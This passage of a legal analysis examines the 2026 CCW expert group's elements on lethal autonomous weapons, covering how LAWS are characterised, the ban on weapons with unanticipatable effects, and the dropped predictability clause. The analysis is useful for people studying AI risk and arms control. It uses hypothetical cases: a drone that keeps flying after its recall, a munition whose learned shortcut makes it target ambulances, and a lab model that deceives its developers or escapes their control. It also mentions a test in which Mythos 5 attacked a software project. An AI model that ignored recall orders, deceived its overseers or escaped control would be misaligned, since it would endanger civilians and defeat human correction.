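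The exception seems to cover the invented long-range drone that flew on after its recall. Headquarters had sent it against one enemy unit, which seems to count as a specific group under the chair's explanation. The drone would then not be LAWS, and the safeguards written for LAWS would not apply to it, even though it comes closer to a loss of control than the other invented weapon. This is because the exception depends on who chose the target, while the drone's fault was that it continued after its owners had changed their minds.

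Brazil raised a related concern about munitions that can loiter for hours or even days in search of a chosen target while the situation on the ground changes. It asked that the exception apply only if the personnel also determine the time and circumstances of the engagement. In den Bosch proposed "the moment of engagement". Singapore and India objected that nobody can set in advance the exact moment when certain existing weapons will strike, and Turkey objected that a second condition would make the text cover loitering munitions and fire-and-forget missiles. Britain suggested "circumstances" and the United States suggested "the timing of the attack".

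On 1 September Singapore proposed a softer condition, that personnel take the anticipated circumstances into account. Brazil replied that this would let through weapons whose users had picked a target but knew nothing about the conditions of the attack. In den Bosch's recorded explanation three days later mentioned neither timing nor circumstances. With a strict condition about circumstances, the text would again cover the recalled drone, because the enemy's surrender changed the circumstances completely.

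The exception is also hard to reconcile with a test of capability, because it depends on what personnel do before a given attack. The same munition could count as LAWS when a commander sends it to look for radars, but not when she sends it against one particular radar, even though its recogniser is equally unreliable in both cases. If it loses that particular radar behind a hill and locks on to an ambulance, the exception could still apply, because the commander had determined a specific target. A lawyer could answer that the munition was always capable of choosing a different target, and so always fell within the characterisation. The chair asked delegations to read the two sentences of paragraph 25(a) together, but this does not decide between the two readings.

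### Where a networked weapon ends

Many modern weapons are spread over several machines. A drone may find the target, a computer elsewhere may classify it, and a launcher many kilometres away may fire. Russia insisted that the characterisation cover such arrangements as well as weapons contained in a single unit, and several states with very different aims agreed. They could not agree on how to describe the link between the parts.

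Aurel Sari argues on EJIL: Talk! that the final choice of words loosened that link. "Functionally integrated" implied that a component belonged to the weapon system only if the weapon needed it to work. For example, a missile battery may use data from a military weather station but can fire without them, so the station would not have been part of the system. Engineers normally design functional integration, whereas components can operate together by chance or for a few minutes. In a large network, the sensor that spots a target and the computer that confirms it may change from one engagement to the next. Sari concludes that the combination that counts as the weapon system is not fixed and cannot necessarily be determined in advance.

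In den Bosch maintained that "operate together" conveys the same meaning in simpler language. United Nations records of the debate give Sari some support, because delegations did not all take the two phrases to mean the same thing. The United Arab Emirates thought the new phrase might be broader and the old one technically more precise. Bangladesh worried that the new phrase created uncertainty about distributed systems. Pakistan accepted it on the understanding that it covers components in separate units. But Britain preferred it because "functionally integrated" had no understood definition, so the old phrase may not have set as clear a limit as Sari supposes.

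Sari also argues that, read literally, the wording might cover individual sensors and computers merely because they are capable of contributing to an attack, which could oblige states to put them through legal review. This argument is less convincing than his first, because the adopted sentence requires the combination to be capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target, and a radar alone cannot do all three. The American delegate had asked for wording to make clear that the system performs these functions, rather than its individual components. India also wanted to protect civilian research on components with peaceful uses. Sari's first argument still holds, because it remains unclear which components make up the combination.

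The boundary matters more when systems can learn to misbehave. If a classifier trained for one army's radar network starts supplying labels to another unit's launchers, a learned shortcut that did little harm in the first setting could cause a wrongful attack in the second. People can apply the safeguards to the classifier only if they know it has become part of a weapon.

### Five cases

The hypothetical munition clearly counts as LAWS because it could kill and the commander gave it only a category of target and an area to search. Hitting ambulances instead of radars does not change its status.

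The text generally does not cover a model that recommends targets to a human. If an officer considers a list of suggested buildings and orders a strike on one, a person has determined the specific target. France told the group that a system is not covered if a human does the targeting in its place. Australia understood that the text did not aim to cover even decision-support systems that provide information to LAWS. The model may have learned a shortcut as bad as the munition's, and the attack may go just as wrong, but only the general law of war applies.

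This case is doubtful when an officer approves each suggestion within seconds because the list is long and the model is usually right. Paragraph 25 contains no test of whether the officer's judgement was real. The December draft called on states to mitigate automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, but only for LAWS. This gap is odd because automation bias is a particular danger in systems that leave the final decision to a human.

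The text may or may not cover a battle-management network, which connects sensors, computers and launchers across a force. If the network can pass a target from camera to launcher with no person in between, it has the capability that paragraph 25 describes. If its commanders use that mode only against incoming missiles and otherwise approve each strike themselves, then on the chair's account the network still counts as LAWS because of what it can do, except in attacks where the personnel determine the specific target. Czechia had warned against automatically including defensive systems that must react in seconds. The sensors, computers and launchers in the network may also change between attacks, so the staff responsible for it might not be able to list what they are responsible for.

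The text usually does not cover offensive cyber agents, which are programs that break into computers without step-by-step human direction. An agent that steals files or blocks a website cannot kill in any ordinary sense. According to the United Nations transcript, Belgium's delegate objected to the phrase "with lethal force" on 1 September because it risked excluding cyber weapons with no inherent lethal or kinetic capability. The adopted reference to loss of life carries much the same risk. An agent built to open a dam's gates could more plausibly be covered, since people downstream could drown. But a state would still have to accept that software is one of the "weapons" that paragraph 25 requires, and Brazil's delegate thought many delegations wanted to leave out systems without physical effects.

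Paragraph 25 does not cover a general-purpose model still in a laboratory, even if the model could fly a drone and choose targets competently. The paragraph describes weapons and components operating together, and the laboratory has no weapon for the model to operate with. If an army later connects the model to armed drones, the combination may become LAWS. Until then, the paragraph does not cover the model even if it deceives its developers or escapes their control.

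### Only in armed conflict

The CCW governs armed conflict, and the drafts limited the characterisation to the CCW's scope. The December 2025 version opened, in square brackets, with "Within the scope of the application of the CCW", and the version on the screen on 31 August opened with the same words. Even without those words, the limit would apply because the elements rely on IHL, which applies to armed conflict, whether between states or within one.

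The elements therefore do not cover police work. If police used an armed drone with machine-learned target recognition against a gang and it killed a bystander, human rights law and national law would apply. The elements would cover the same drone if a state used it against rebels in a civil war. Human Rights Watch and Portugal wanted paragraph 35, on the lawful use of LAWS, to refer to international law as a whole, partly because human rights law still applies in war. Turkey wanted it to refer only to IHL. The United States proposed referring to the rules applicable in armed conflict, arguing that any use of LAWS will necessarily be an attack under IHL.

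That argument is sound for most uses in war, but it fits some failures badly. Additional Protocol I defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary. A weapon that struck the soldiers who launched it would not be carrying out an attack in that sense, at least on a strict reading.

The text partly covers peacetime testing. The December draft included measures for states to test LAWS, review their legality and take the prohibitions into account during design and development. These steps normally happen before any war and are meant to make later use in armed conflict lawful. If a prototype flies off its test range and kills a farmer, the rules on attacks do not apply, because nobody has used it in an armed conflict. The July 2026 test in which Mythos 5 attacked a real software project is even further outside the text's scope, because it involved neither an armed conflict nor a weapon.

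## The ban on weapons whose effects cannot be anticipated and limited

The adopted elements follow the two-tier approach, which prohibits some autonomous weapons outright and regulates the rest. A munition like the one over the invented valley counts as LAWS under paragraph 25, but that alone does not make its use unlawful. The prohibition most likely to cover it is paragraph 32, which bans LAWS whose effects in an attack people cannot anticipate and limit. It concerns a weapon's effects, whatever their cause, so it could apply even when nobody made a mistake and nothing broke.

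### How the two tiers came about

In May 2021 the ICRC recommended that states adopt new binding rules on autonomous weapons. The rules would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. They would also ban the use of autonomous weapons against people and restrict all other autonomous weapons, for example by limiting their targets and the area and duration of their use.

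The expert group was discussing a narrower idea at the time. Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work* lists the points the group considered as a possible basis for consensus in 2021. One was that using a weapon is unlawful if its effects "cannot be limited in accordance with IHL". This point did not mention predicting or anticipating those effects.

A year later, the GGE on LAWS's *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) recorded "an option that prohibits and regulates on the basis of IHL" among several others. Eight European states, including France and Germany, had proposed banning weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulating the rest. Eleven states, most of them Latin American, submitted a draft Protocol VI.

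China's paper that year divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. Its definition of the unacceptable class came unusually close to describing a loss of control. Nobody could stop such a weapon once it had started, and it could learn by itself and extend its abilities beyond what people expect. But a weapon apparently needed these and all the other features on a list of five to count as unacceptable, so few states would ever have wanted to build one.

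By 2023 the group had agreed on the outline of both tiers. Its report that year included the limits on targets, duration and scope, and ruled out deploying a weapon that cannot comply with international law, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*.

Paragraphs 31 to 33 of the adopted elements form the prohibiting tier. Paragraph 31 covers weapons that no army could use lawfully because they inherently cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or cannot comply with IHL for some other reason. Paragraph 33 prohibits directing attacks at civilians or civilian objects. The regulating tier starts at paragraph 34, which permits the use of LAWS only in accordance with IHL, and continues with human control, legal review and further safeguards.

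Paragraph 33 does little to address learned misbehaviour. The draft referred to making civilians "the object of an attack by LAWS". According to the transcript of 2 September in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the American delegate objected that LAWS are not persons and so have no object of attack, and preferred "by means of LAWS". Both wordings require someone to direct the attack at civilians, but nobody directed the munition at the ambulances.

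Delegates also disagreed about the verb in these paragraphs. On 3 September, Russia asked to replace "it is prohibited" with "must not be used", as a matter of style (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). Norway, Switzerland, Cuba, Austria, Panama and Peru defended the original because it made the two tiers visible, although Norway conceded that the meaning was more or less the same. Russia seems to have succeeded on at least two of the three paragraphs, since Turkey's delegate listed 31 and 32 the next day among the paragraphs expressed with "must", according to the United Nations transcript.

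The elements omit the ban on using autonomous weapons against people. The ICRC argued in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that this absence significantly undermined the draft, as did the removal of a rule restricting LAWS to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. The ICRC's 2021 proposal on unpredictable weapons survives only in paragraph 32, which uses a different standard. The 2021 standard was whether people could understand, predict and explain a weapon's effects. Under paragraph 32, they must be able to anticipate and limit those effects, which an army might manage without understanding the weapon very well.

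### The wording and its model in Article 51(4)

The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS prohibits the use of LAWS "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited as required by ...". The July 2026 draft has essentially the same test. The United States was still asking for significant edits on 3 September, the day before the group adopted its report.

Paragraph 32 differs from paragraph 31 in its closing words about circumstances. The same weapon can be lawful in one place and fall under paragraph 32 in another. An army might lawfully use a radar-hunting munition over an uninhabited desert but not over a town, where its mistakes could kill civilians.

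The phrase "cannot be anticipated and limited" is ambiguous. It could prohibit a weapon unless its effects can be both anticipated and limited, or only if they can be neither. An army that confines a wholly unpredictable weapon to a small area has limited its effects without anticipating them in any detail, so the weapon would pass the second test but might fail the first. The first reading fits better, because the draft says that IHL requires anticipating and limiting effects, and IHL does not let an army choose between foreseeing harm and containing it.

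Much of the paragraph comes from Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I, which prohibits indiscriminate attacks and defines three kinds: (a) attacks not directed at a specific military objective, (b) attacks using a weapon or method that cannot be directed at one, and (c) attacks using "a method or means of combat the effects of which cannot be limited" as the protocol requires. In each case, the attack is indiscriminate only if, as a result, it is of a nature to strike military objectives and civilians without distinction.

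The German V-2 rocket of the Second World War is a standard example under (b), because its crews could aim at a city but not at a barracks inside it. Biological agents are an example under (c), because an infection that starts among soldiers can spread to anyone. The munition over the valley resembles neither, because it flew precisely into the vehicle it had selected and its small warhead did not spread harm beyond that.

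A lawyer for the victims might still invoke (b), arguing that the army had really directed the munition at tall masts. The army's lawyer would answer that the munition could be directed at radars, had found them reliably in tests and would have found one in the valley if one had been there. The army probably has the stronger argument on the ordinary meaning of "cannot", because an aiming system that fails in some conditions is different from one that never works.

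The word "anticipated" does not appear in Article 51(4) but does appear in the next paragraph of the protocol, in the rule on proportionality, which requires attackers to weigh expected civilian harm against anticipated military advantage. They cannot do this without some expectation of what the weapon will do. Switzerland's delegate made the same point on 3 September, asking how a state could assess collateral damage if it could not predict a system's effects. Paragraph 32 therefore combines two existing ideas, and makes the inability to anticipate a weapon's effects grounds for an outright ban, where the older law treats it mostly as part of a commander's judgement.

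### Three ways to read "anticipated"

On the most demanding reading, the people using a weapon must know every action it will take. The munition fails this test because the commander did not know which vehicle it would attack, or whether it would attack at all. Every other weapon covered by the text would fail too, since LAWS select their own targets and a user who knew each selection in advance would not need that function. No weapons would be left in the regulating tier, which can't be what the group intended. Pakistan, a leading supporter of strict rules, told the group that it was not seeking absolute predictability and that nobody could achieve it.

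A second reading requires users to know only the range of possible effects. The commander could say that the munition would stay within a fixed area, fly for no more than two hours and detonate one warhead on one vehicle, and all of this turned out to be true. The munition passes this test, despite the ambulances, because the worst outcome was within that range.

The long-range drone that ignored its recall also passes this test. Headquarters knew that one warhead might explode at the position of one enemy unit, and that is what happened. But the unit had since surrendered, and IHL forbids attacks on people who have surrendered. Even a completely accurate prediction of the range of physical effects can omit the fact that makes an attack unlawful.

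The third reading requires an estimate of how likely the harm is. The CCW has used probabilities before. Under its amended protocol on mines, at most one in ten of certain anti-personnel mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and at most one in a thousand may still work as a mine after 120 days. Paragraph 32 contains no figure, but proportionality already requires a rough judgement of likelihood, so this reading probably fits the words "as required by IHL" best.

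It also shows where learned systems cause trouble. Suppose the tests had shown that the recogniser mistakes one vehicle in 200 for a radar, and the commander had allowed for ten civilian vehicles straying into the valley. If the errors are independent, the chance that the recogniser wrongly selects at least one of the ten is 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 5 per cent, and the chance that it selects three particular ambulances in a row is 1 in 200³, or one in eight million.

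In the valley, all three mistakes were close to certain. The ambulances had the feature that the recogniser relied on, so the test figure did not apply to them. The errors also had a common cause, so it was wrong to multiply their chances. The test figures for the pneumonia networks that Zech and colleagues studied likewise did not apply to X-rays from a third institution.

The commander had an estimate of the munition's effects that was based on honest tests but badly wrong. If paragraph 32 follows the rest of IHL in judging people on the information reasonably available to them, she did what the law required. If the standard is instead whether anyone could have foreseen the true effects, the answer depends on how thorough an investigation could have been. An investigator who had the training pictures and suspected a problem with masts might have found the fault in an afternoon.

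The draft does not specify who must be able to anticipate the effects. A related measure in the December text refers to "those responsible for their use", which suggests commanders and their staff. That favours the army in the first incident, because learned misbehaviour in the strict sense occurs despite reasonable care. Once investigators have reported on the ambulances, however, a commander who launches the same munition before anyone has found the cause can no longer rely on the old test results. On this interpretation, paragraph 32 does little to prevent the first accident, but it could ground the whole fleet soon afterwards.

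The drone is an easier case for prohibition under the third reading. Its developers had almost no data on what it would do if a recall arrived while the target was still within reach. A careful reviewer could have noticed that gap before launch, whereas the evidence on the munition looked sound but was misleading. Enemy units sometimes surrender, so a headquarters that cannot say whether the drone will turn back would struggle to claim that it can anticipate the drone's effects. Unfortunately, the exception in paragraph 25 for a specific group of targets may mean that the drone does not count as LAWS.

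### Unverifiable goals and outer limits

Nobody can yet verify which goal a large neural network has learned, whether from its training scores, by testing or by inspection. Supporters of a broad reading can argue that, without knowing the goal, people cannot know what the system will do in new conditions, which arise constantly in war and are sometimes created by the enemy. People therefore could not anticipate the effects of such a weapon in an attack, and paragraph 32 would prohibit its use whether or not anyone was negligent.

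Without qualification, this argument would also rule out human soldiers, whose goals nobody can fully verify either. On 2 September Turkey raised a similar worry about a later clause on predictability, saying that no one could give an absolute guarantee for "any complex system, human operated or otherwise". The comparison with soldiers is limited, though, because armies have centuries of experience of how soldiers fail, and soldiers differ from one another, while three thousand copies of one recogniser can all fail in the same minute for the same reason.

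A better reply is that the goal is unknown, but a commander can anticipate a weapon's effects without knowing why they happen. If a munition has fuel for two hours, carries one small warhead and cannot leave an empty stretch of desert, the worst it can do is destroy something in that desert, whatever goal its software has. The commander can anticipate that outcome and accept it. The December draft supports this argument because it lists limits on targets, time, area and the number of engagements as ways to ensure that people can adequately anticipate and control a weapon's effects.

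The reply works in the desert case. It is weaker in the valley case, where all the limits held but three ambulances were still hit. Limits on area and time cap the amount of damage, but they do not determine who suffers it. They remove the need to distinguish civilians from soldiers only if no civilians can enter the area during the flight, and in the valley civilians could enter by road.

The reply also depends on what enforces the limits. No planner can extend two hours of fuel. But a boundary that exists only as a line on a map in the planner's own software works only if the planner follows it, as it was supposed to follow the recall. An army that relies on such a boundary is assuming that the planner will work correctly, even though that is in doubt. An independent circuit that cuts the engine at the boundary would avoid this problem.

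The reply is even weaker when many weapons are launched together. The most harm one warhead could do is small, but if three thousand warheads with the same software were launched over an inhabited region, the worst case would be so harmful that no commander could justify it under proportionality. The commander would have to argue that the worst case was very unlikely. The usual calculation wouldn't support that argument, because it assumes that errors are independent, and a shared software fault could affect all the warheads at once.

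Paragraph 32 can accommodate these differences because it refers to the circumstances of use. Its most defensible application to learned systems would allow a weapon with an unverified goal where independent physical limits make the worst case acceptable. It would prohibit the weapon where acceptability depends on the learned component behaving well and there is no good evidence that it will. This would cover some cases of loss of control, including a large swarm that relies on its own software to stay within its boundaries. It would not cover the single munition over the valley, at least until a first accident. States could reasonably object that even this application reads a technical theory into a short legal text.

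On 3 September Russia proposed adding to paragraph 32 a passage that the group had agreed in 2019. It would have listed the "risk of loss of control of the system" among the risks for states to consider "as appropriate" when they design, develop, test and deploy LAWS. Russia sees no case for new restrictions, and considering a risk is a much weaker duty than refraining from use. Still, the passage would have applied before a weapon reached the battlefield and made clear that loss of control is part of the subject. The United States also wanted changes to the paragraph, and the chair, in den Bosch, set the paragraph aside for later.

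### A restatement or a new rule

The ICRC regards paragraph 32 as essential. It says the paragraph, together with a later clause on whether LAWS are predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, "reflects and operationalizes" the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and indiscriminate attacks. The new text describes what an army must be able to do with an autonomous weapon to avoid the result that existing law prohibits.

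The United States called the paragraph unclear and said it duplicated the general requirement to use LAWS in accordance with IHL (then paragraph 35, now paragraph 34). Its delegate was willing to work with the ideas of limiting and anticipating effects, but not to create "a new prohibition that is already covered by existing prohibitions". The next day the United States added that paragraphs 32 and 33 overlapped with paragraph 31, and asked what was insufficient about earlier agreed language.

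A rule can be called both new and a duplicate because lawyers normally assume that every provision adds something to a text. If one paragraph already requires compliance with IHL, a tribunal might conclude that a second must require something more, and the American delegation did not want to leave that extra requirement to be decided later. The objection is fair as a point about drafting but less persuasive about substance, because a commander would not learn from the general requirement that being unable to foresee a weapon's effects can itself be a reason not to use it.

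How well paragraph 32 covers learned misbehaviour depends on whether it adds anything to existing law. If it only restates that law, states must already comply with it, whatever happens to the elements. But it then covers the munition no better than Article 51(4) and the proportionality rule, which mostly excuse a commander who relied on good tests. If "anticipated" has independent force, the paragraph could prohibit a weapon whose damage is limited but whose choice of target nobody can foresee. That rule would be more useful, but it would bind nobody until states put it into a binding instrument.

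Turkey said in its statement of 4 September that paragraphs such as 32 reflect existing obligations and apply to each state, including those outside Additional Protocol I, only to the extent of that state's own obligations. On this reading, states could have different obligations under the same phrase, "as required by IHL". The difference may be small in practice, since the ICRC and many states regard the ban on indiscriminate attacks as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty. But Turkey expressly declined to accept the text as evidence of such custom.

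Other delegations wanted the elements to go further than existing law. Ireland said that IHL is "a floor, not a ceiling". Ireland and the ICRC both pointed to the amended protocol on mines, which restates general rules in one article and sets specific restrictions for mines in others. That precedent is a good answer to the claim that the CCW should never add to IHL. Paragraph 32 is much less specific than the mines protocol, which sets the failure rate engineers must meet and by what day. It requires only that the weapon's effects be foreseeable enough to satisfy IHL.

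### The deleted paragraph on manufacture and transfer

Paragraph 32 applies to use. Until the last week, another paragraph covered the stages before use. In the December draft from the GGE on LAWS, that paragraph said that states "shall refrain from manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, or transferring" LAWS that they could not use in compliance with IHL. States could keep a minimum number for training and developing countermeasures, but had to destroy them once they no longer needed them.

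By late August that exception had gone. The paragraph lost some support as a result, because India thought the two sentences had balanced each other. On 2 September India's delegate said that IHL prohibitions generally cover use, and suggested that a sentence on taking the elements into account in design, development and use already dealt with much of the concern. The United States and Russia wanted to delete that sentence too.

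Turkey asked to delete the whole paragraph. Its delegate argued that IHL does not generally prohibit making or selling weapons, except under treaties negotiated for that purpose, such as those on chemical weapons and cluster munitions. The delegate also said that a non-binding text was the wrong place to legislate on procurement and industrial policy. France wanted to keep the core of the paragraph but thought the details needed more technical work so that the paragraph would not hamper research into countermeasures.

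Turkey's description of the law is broadly right, but the CCW contains a counter-example. Its Protocol IV prohibits parties from using blinding laser weapons and from transferring them to anyone. The treaty therefore already includes a ban that applies before a weapon reaches the battlefield, although Turkey could answer that Protocol IV is binding and the elements are not.

The chair removed the paragraph from the draft he circulated on 3 September, and the later paragraphs moved up by one. According to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon, Germany said it deeply regretted the loss and still considered these issues an integral part of future negotiations. Chile, Cuba, Ireland and New Zealand also objected or expressed regret, but none of them made the paragraph's return a condition for accepting the text.

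The deletion probably matters less for learned misbehaviour than the protests suggest. The deleted paragraph covered only LAWS that nobody could use lawfully. A munition with a hidden fault is lawful to use in an empty desert, so a state could have kept building it. A speaker from Nottingham University proposed a broader version, under which states would refrain from making or transferring LAWS prohibited under paragraph 31 or 32. But whether paragraph 32 prohibits a weapon depends on the circumstances of use, which a manufacturer cannot know in advance, so this version would have needed much more drafting.

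The loss is more serious when one state sells such a weapon to another. The seller has the training pictures, knows roughly which landscapes and vehicles they show, and may have records of earlier failures. The buyer may receive little more than a manual and a test score, then use the munition in a country where ambulances carry tall masts. A rule on transfer could have required the seller to consider where the weapon was going. Without one, paragraph 32 leaves the buyer's commander to anticipate the effects of a system whose training pictures she has never seen.

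## Predictable, reliable, traceable, explainable: the disputed requirement

Paragraph 32 leaves it to commanders to anticipate a weapon's effects. For part of 2026, the draft elements also stated that LAWS should be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, which would have helped commanders do this. The adopted elements contain none of these words, and Human Rights Watch reported their removal three days after the adoption.

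The adopted report keeps a more general phrase. According to the United Nations transcript, when the chair, in den Bosch, presented the report to the parties, he mentioned a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of LAWS "can be understood" in different circumstances. In the drafts, similar wording opened the paragraph after the one on legal reviews. Legal reviews are now in paragraph 37, so the phrase is very probably in paragraph 38.

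The disputed paragraph almost certainly uses "should", so "requirement" seems too strong a word for it. On 2 September Norway described the paragraph as expressly non-binding, and the American redraft of it that day began "States should, as appropriate, ensure". Two days later Turkey listed paragraphs that use "must", and its list skipped from 37 to 41, though Turkey said the list was incomplete.

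The text does not directly require a weapon that uses machine learning to be predictable, but it may do so indirectly if nobody can understand a weapon's anticipated effects without being able to predict them.

### How the words came and went

Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) lists a version of the chair's rolling text dated 26 November 2024 and revisions from March, May and September 2025. In den Bosch later said that the clause on the four properties had been discussed extensively throughout the various versions. The clause was no longer in the text by December 2025. Acheson's *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (2026) reports that some participants in an online meeting in January 2026 said that agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing.

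Campaigners pressed for the requirement's return at the March session. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement to delegates, argues that people can understand a system's effects only if the system is predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The coalition also wanted to delete the phrase "in addition to their legal obligations" from the start of the draft section, because it wanted the measures there to be legal obligations too.

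The words came back in the middle of the year. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a rolling text of 5 June and a draft final report of 7 July, in which the clause was paragraph 39(c). In early August, in den Bosch suggested a revised version, numbered 40(c). He removed "adequately" before "predictable and reliable" because he thought it ambiguous, and he extended the predictability requirement to cover a weapon's effects as well as its operation.

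Under the August version, as delegates quoted it in September, states should ensure that LAWS operate in a predictable and reliable manner when they identify, select and engage targets. States should also ensure that the functioning and effects of LAWS are predictable, explainable and traceable.

Adding effects extended the requirement, because a weapon can operate exactly as predicted and still have effects that nobody foresaw. A missile may hit the intended warehouse, for example, but ignite fertiliser that nobody knew was inside, causing an explosion that flattens the street. Effects depend on the surroundings as well as the weapon. Israel objected for this reason, saying that predictable effects suggested a degree of certainty that IHL does not demand.

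The clause was still in the text on 2 September. In den Bosch, who called the four properties "the abilities", urged delegates to discuss the concepts instead of arguing about whether to delete them. At the end of the morning he conceded that the clause needed more work and little time remained. He spent his evenings that week on paragraph 25 and human control. He circulated a revised draft on the morning of 3 September, and the four words had been removed by the time the group adopted its report on the evening of 4 September.

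### Who wanted which word

Pakistan made the most systematic case for the clause, giving each word its own function. The draft required people to decide, based on anticipated effects, whether an attack would comply with IHL. This requires predictability, because people must be able to anticipate the weapon's behaviour, and reliability, because their decision is meaningful only if the weapon then behaves that way consistently. The draft also called for individual accountability and effective investigations, and Pakistan argued that states cannot establish either afterwards unless traceability and explainability are built in. Brazil grouped the words in the same way, and the ICRC called them "bridging concepts" for ensuring compliance with IHL.

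Opponents objected to the clause for different reasons and to different degrees. The table lists positions from the morning of 2 September, taken from the United Nations transcript.

| Delegation | Predictable | Reliable | Traceable | Explainable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan, Brazil, Ireland, Belgium | keep | keep | keep | keep |
| France | add a qualifier | keep | add a qualifier | add a qualifier |
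| Turkey | add a qualifier | add a qualifier | no specific objection | no specific objection |
| India | open to rewording | open to rewording | reservations | reservations |
| Israel | add a qualifier, drop effects | add a qualifier | delete | delete |
| United Arab Emirates | supports the aim, but no agreed definition | supports the aim | no agreed definition | no agreed definition |
| Russia | define first | no specific objection | define first | define first |
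| China | delete | keep | delete | delete |
| United States | leave out | test for it | leave out | leave out |

No delegation in the table wanted to remove reliability. Russia even justified its own amendment on testing by the need for reliable weapons. Delegations might have agreed to a clause on reliability alone, but of the four properties, reliability would have helped least against learned misbehaviour, since the hypothetical munition over the valley had passed its reliability tests.

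Russia's delegate said that the other three concepts were unclear and that his delegation did not know how anyone would apply them in practice. He offered to help define them. The United Arab Emirates, which was more supportive of the clause, also said that the terms had no agreed technical or legal definition, and it did not want them to become absolute technical requirements.

This objection is worth taking seriously because states did use the words differently. India had reservations about "traceable", but in the same speech it asked states to ensure "proper tracing and record keeping" so that weapons do not reach terrorists. In arms control, tracing usually means following a weapon from its maker to its current holder, whereas the supporters of 40(c) meant being able to find out how a weapon arrived at a decision.

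Norway accepted that the group might not share an exhaustive understanding of the concepts, but thought them clear enough for a starting point because the text was not yet the instrument itself. IHL treaties also leave some terms open. Additional Protocol I does not say how much civilian harm is "excessive", and armies have applied the rule for decades. But lawyers have had those decades to argue over cases, whereas nobody has yet had to decide whether a particular weapon was explainable enough.

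In den Bosch had removed "adequately" to make the clause clearer, but this gave several moderate states a reason to oppose it. "Absolute predictability is not a realistic technical standard for learning systems," Turkey's delegate said, and she asked for "adequately" or something similar to be put back. France made a similar request, and Turkey said that Norway and Singapore had done so too in informal consultations. Norway told the meeting that nobody reading the clause in good faith would take it to demand certainty, but it was willing to consider a qualifier if that helped.

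Restoring the qualifier would not have satisfied the United States, which argued that IHL contains no abstract duty to understand a weapon system. It offered to have states test the reliability of LAWS and to link this to the rules on attacks. China objected on grounds of sovereignty. Its delegate wanted to respect countries' different circumstances and avoid interfering in their domestic affairs, and no definition or qualifier can meet that objection. South Korea suggested moving the clause to a separate paragraph in which states would merely be encouraged to pursue these properties. That was probably the most promising compromise, though the commitment would have been very weak.

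### Predictability and reliability come apart

Predictability is how well people can say in advance what a system will do and with what effects. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), written by Arthur Holland Michel for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, distinguishes two forms. Technical predictability concerns whether a system performs in use as consistently as it did in testing or on its training data. Operational predictability concerns whether people can anticipate its individual actions in the field. Every autonomous weapon is somewhat unpredictable in the operational sense, even when it works perfectly, because nobody knows exactly what it will encounter.

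The commander in the valley had accepted operational unpredictability. She sent the munition out because she did not know where the radars were. But she was relying on its technical predictability, which failed the first time a vehicle drove into view with a mast that was not a radar.

Reliability is the degree to which a system performs its function consistently under stated conditions. Engineers often express it as a probability, such as a fuse working 99 times in 100 at temperatures above freezing. The munition was reliable in this sense because the stated conditions were those of the test pictures.

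A system can be reliable without being predictable. For example, a supply drone with a learned route planner might deliver its load on 99 flights out of 100, but take a completely different route whenever the wind shifts a little. Its owners can rely on the delivery but can't predict which villages the drone will fly over. That hardly matters if the drone is carrying food, but it matters a great deal if the drone is armed and may attack what it finds along the way.

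A system's overall error rate can also be predictable when its individual errors are not. Suppose a recogniser mislabels one vehicle in 200 and its errors are independent. Over 10,000 vehicles, its owners can expect about 50 errors, and the actual number will nearly always fall between 36 and 64, but they can't tell in advance which vehicles it will mislabel. Knowing the overall rate may be enough for a factory that sorts parcels, but a commander who sends out one munition needs to know how it will label the vehicles in one valley.

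Predictability also depends on what the person making the prediction knows. The recogniser's software was fixed, so it always gave the same answer for the same picture. Anyone who knew about the masts could have predicted the attack on the ambulances with near certainty. An enemy who discovered the shortcut would have understood the weapon better than the commander who launched it, and could have drawn the munition away from the radars by tying a pole to an old lorry.

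This is a reason to prefer a qualified clause to an absolute one, as Turkey did. How much an army needs to know depends on where it sends the weapon, so "adequately predictable" could reasonably require very little over an empty desert and a great deal over a town. The disadvantage of a qualified clause is that the army in the valley would have sincerely called its munition adequately predictable, citing the same test score it would have used to show reliability.

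A demand for predictability would have helped only if it had led someone to look for conditions the tests had left out. The American proposal to test for reliability would not obviously have led anyone to do that, because a tester can measure reliability by choosing conditions and counting successes. To find out whether a weapon is predictable, the tester has to ask where its behaviour might change.

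### Tracing a decision back to the data

A system is traceable if people can reconstruct afterwards the data, design choices and processing behind its output. Britain read traceability as covering data lineage and decision logic. Data lineage is the history of the training data: who collected the pictures, where and when, who labelled them, and what the developers left out. Decision logic is, in some sense, the reasoning that led from the camera image to the attack.

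Older software makes decision logic fairly easy to trace. If a programmer wrote a rule allowing the weapon to attack a vehicle with a certain radar signal and speed, an investigator can read the rule and check the two measurements. A neural network contains no such rule. Investigators can record every number it computed and reproduce the decision exactly, but they cannot learn from several million multiplications why it chose, for example, an ambulance as a target. For learned systems, the British reading of traceability therefore already includes much of what other delegations called explainability.

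Data lineage is a less demanding requirement, and it would probably have solved the case in the valley without a theory of how neural networks work. Suppose the munition had radioed back its last pictures and the labels it gave them. The investigators could run the ambulance picture through a copy of the recogniser and get the same wrong label, then erase the mast and see the label change. They could then search the training pictures for masts and find that every radar had one and no other vehicle did.

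It does require the pictures. A loitering munition destroys its own records when it explodes, and if the enemy is jamming its radio, it may be unable to send them beforehand. Armies would have to plan for this, for example by storing the images in a capsule that survives the impact or by keeping observation drones nearby. A non-binding clause would not have forced anyone to pay for these measures, but it would have given buyers a reason to ask for them.

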